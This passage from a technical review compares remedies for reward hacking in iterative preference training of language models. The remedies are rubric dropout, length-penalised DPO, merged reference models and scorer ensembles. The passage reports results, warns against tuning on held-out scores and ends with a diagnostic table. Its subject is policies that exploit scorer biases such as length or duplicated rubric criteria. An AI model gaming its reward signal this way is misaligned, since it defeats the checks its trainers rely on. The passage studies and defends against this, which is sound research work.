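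With the 8-billion-parameter policy and f at about 50%, the held-out science score averaged 57.4% between steps 400 and 600, compared with 50.4% without dropout. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended both runs to two passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps.

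The medical results are much less certain. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 2.0 points and the 4-billion-parameter policy 3.0 points. But Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter set-up twice, and the scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so the gain disappeared in the repeat. The 3.1-point difference between runs with the same settings also makes it hard to choose the best f, because the medical scores for values from 20% to 60% were all within 2.4 points of each other. The 7-point science gain is harder to put down to chance, although it too comes from one run per setting.

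Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, so that both are dropped half the time. In science, this raised the late score by a further 1.5 to 2.2 points, depending on model size.

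### Penalising length

In Liu and colleagues' length-regularised DPO, the loss from round 2 onwards includes the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\lambda m + \gamma(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)\big]$$

Here m measures, on a log scale, how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and γ is 0.02. At the start of a round m is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the penalty, the weight falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the policy learns much less from that pair, and rises to 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

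After three rounds with the length penalty, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 50.5%, compared with 45.5% without the penalty, and answers were less than half as long. The uncorrected win rate was 50.3%, almost the same as the corrected one, whereas the two differed by 12 points without the penalty. A wide gap between the corrected and uncorrected win rates is therefore a useful warning of length bias.

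The other benchmarks improved less clearly. On Arena-Hard the penalty raised the win rate from 18.1% to 20.7%, still below the 22.1% reached after DPO on the first batch alone. With 500 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so none of the differences is conclusive. Accuracy on GSM8K ended 6.2 points below the starting model's. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a long answer isn't necessarily verbose, so a length penalty can also discourage useful detail. The penalty also doesn't correct the scorer's other biases.

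### Merging models from several rounds

*TPMM-DPO* builds the next reference model by averaging the weights of the supervised model and the policies from all rounds so far, instead of using the latest policy alone. It learns how much each model should count by testing which mixture best separates chosen from rejected answers, with an extra term that keeps the mixture from relying on a single model. The finished model is still the policy from the last round, not a mixture.

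The table gives win rates over the supervised model after three rounds, for different shares of flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | Latest policy as reference | Merged reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate on prompts from another dataset also rose, from 51.1% to 58.7%. The paper attributes the gains to less accumulated label noise, but merging added 6.9 points even with clean labels. A likely reason is that the merged reference stays closer to earlier policies, so the penalty also covers part of the movement from earlier rounds.

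Merging doesn't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong. When 70% of the labels were flipped, so that most pairs favoured the worse answer, the win rate with a merged reference still fell from 49.2% after round 1 to 46.4% after round 3, though more slowly than without merging.

A simpler remedy, a version of DPO that adjusts the loss for the rate of wrong labels, did nearly as well against random errors. With 10% of labels flipped, it reached 65.9%, 2.5 points below the more complex remedy. The test used 1,000 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

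### How the remedies compare

These experiments used different models, scorers and tests, so the size of one gain says little about the size of another.

| Remedy | Tested by | Best main result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers with different random seeds | Coste and colleagues | Final gold score up about 75% in best-of-n with noisy labels | Errors that all the scorers share |
| Scorers with separate pretraining | Eisenstein and colleagues | Win rate of 90%, compared with 85.3% for one scorer | Excess lists, length and copying |
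| Rubric Dropout | Yang and colleagues | Late science score up 7.0 points | A 16.4-point fall from the peak |
| Length penalty | Liu and colleagues | Length-corrected win rate up 5.0 points | Lower accuracy in mathematics |
| Merged reference model | *TPMM-DPO* | Win rate up 8.7 points after three rounds with 10% of labels flipped | Consistent bias |

Wolf and colleagues compared several remedies in one set-up and found pooling labels and restarting from the supervised model more reliable than combining old scorers or averaging policies. This suggests that gathering new information about the policy's answers should come first. The methods in the table are more useful for making each batch of labels last longer.

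### Tuning a remedy on the held-out score

Every remedy has settings, and choosing them by the held-out score makes that score a target. Repeated tuning makes the held-out set less reliable and favours settings that exploit the held-out judge's biases. If the judge's scores also favour long answers, for example, tuning the length penalty on them will select a penalty that is too weak.

Published results have this problem too. *TPMM-DPO* tried six strengths for the term that keeps the mixture balanced, and win rates ranged from 63.0% to 68.4%. The paper adopted the strength with the highest win rate and reported that win rate as its main result. A plain average of the models reached 63.7%, so the advantage of learned weights depends on this choice. Coste and colleagues likewise chose the KL penalty for each method in their main PPO comparison by its final gold score. That is reasonable in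 an experiment that defines the gold score as the truth, but a team training a real model has no such score.

Choosing settings by something other than the held-out score is safer. A team can set a length penalty that keeps answers about as long as those people preferred in the diagnostic pairs. It can then test that one setting on prompts not used to choose it and have people judge a sample of the answers.

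The team should also change one thing at a time and, if possible, rerun the failed round unchanged as a control. Yang and colleagues' repeated runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points after a single rerun may have nothing to do with the remedy.

### From pattern to action

Each action below assumes that the team has already returned to the last checkpoint before the fall.

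| Observed pattern | Most likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy's saved answers now get a different held-out score | The held-out judge has changed | Fix the judge's version and score every checkpoint again |
| People prefer the new answers in the disputed pairs | Fault in the held-out judge | Replace the judge, score again, and resume from the newer policy if the fall disappears |
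| People prefer the old answers, and one feature explains most cases | A single scorer bias | Correct for that feature and rerun the round |
| People prefer the old answers for many different reasons | Several scorer biases | Label answers from both policies and retrain the scorer, or use a stronger one |
| The new policy is better on training prompts but worse on new ones | Stale prompts | Replace the prompts and rerun the round |
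| The held-out score peaked partway through the round | Too large a step | End the round sooner or raise λ |
| The training score fell as well | Unstable training or a pipeline fault | Check the pipeline, then lower the learning rate |
| The fall returns after a rerun with new labels | Little left to gain with this method | Stop and keep the restored checkpoint |
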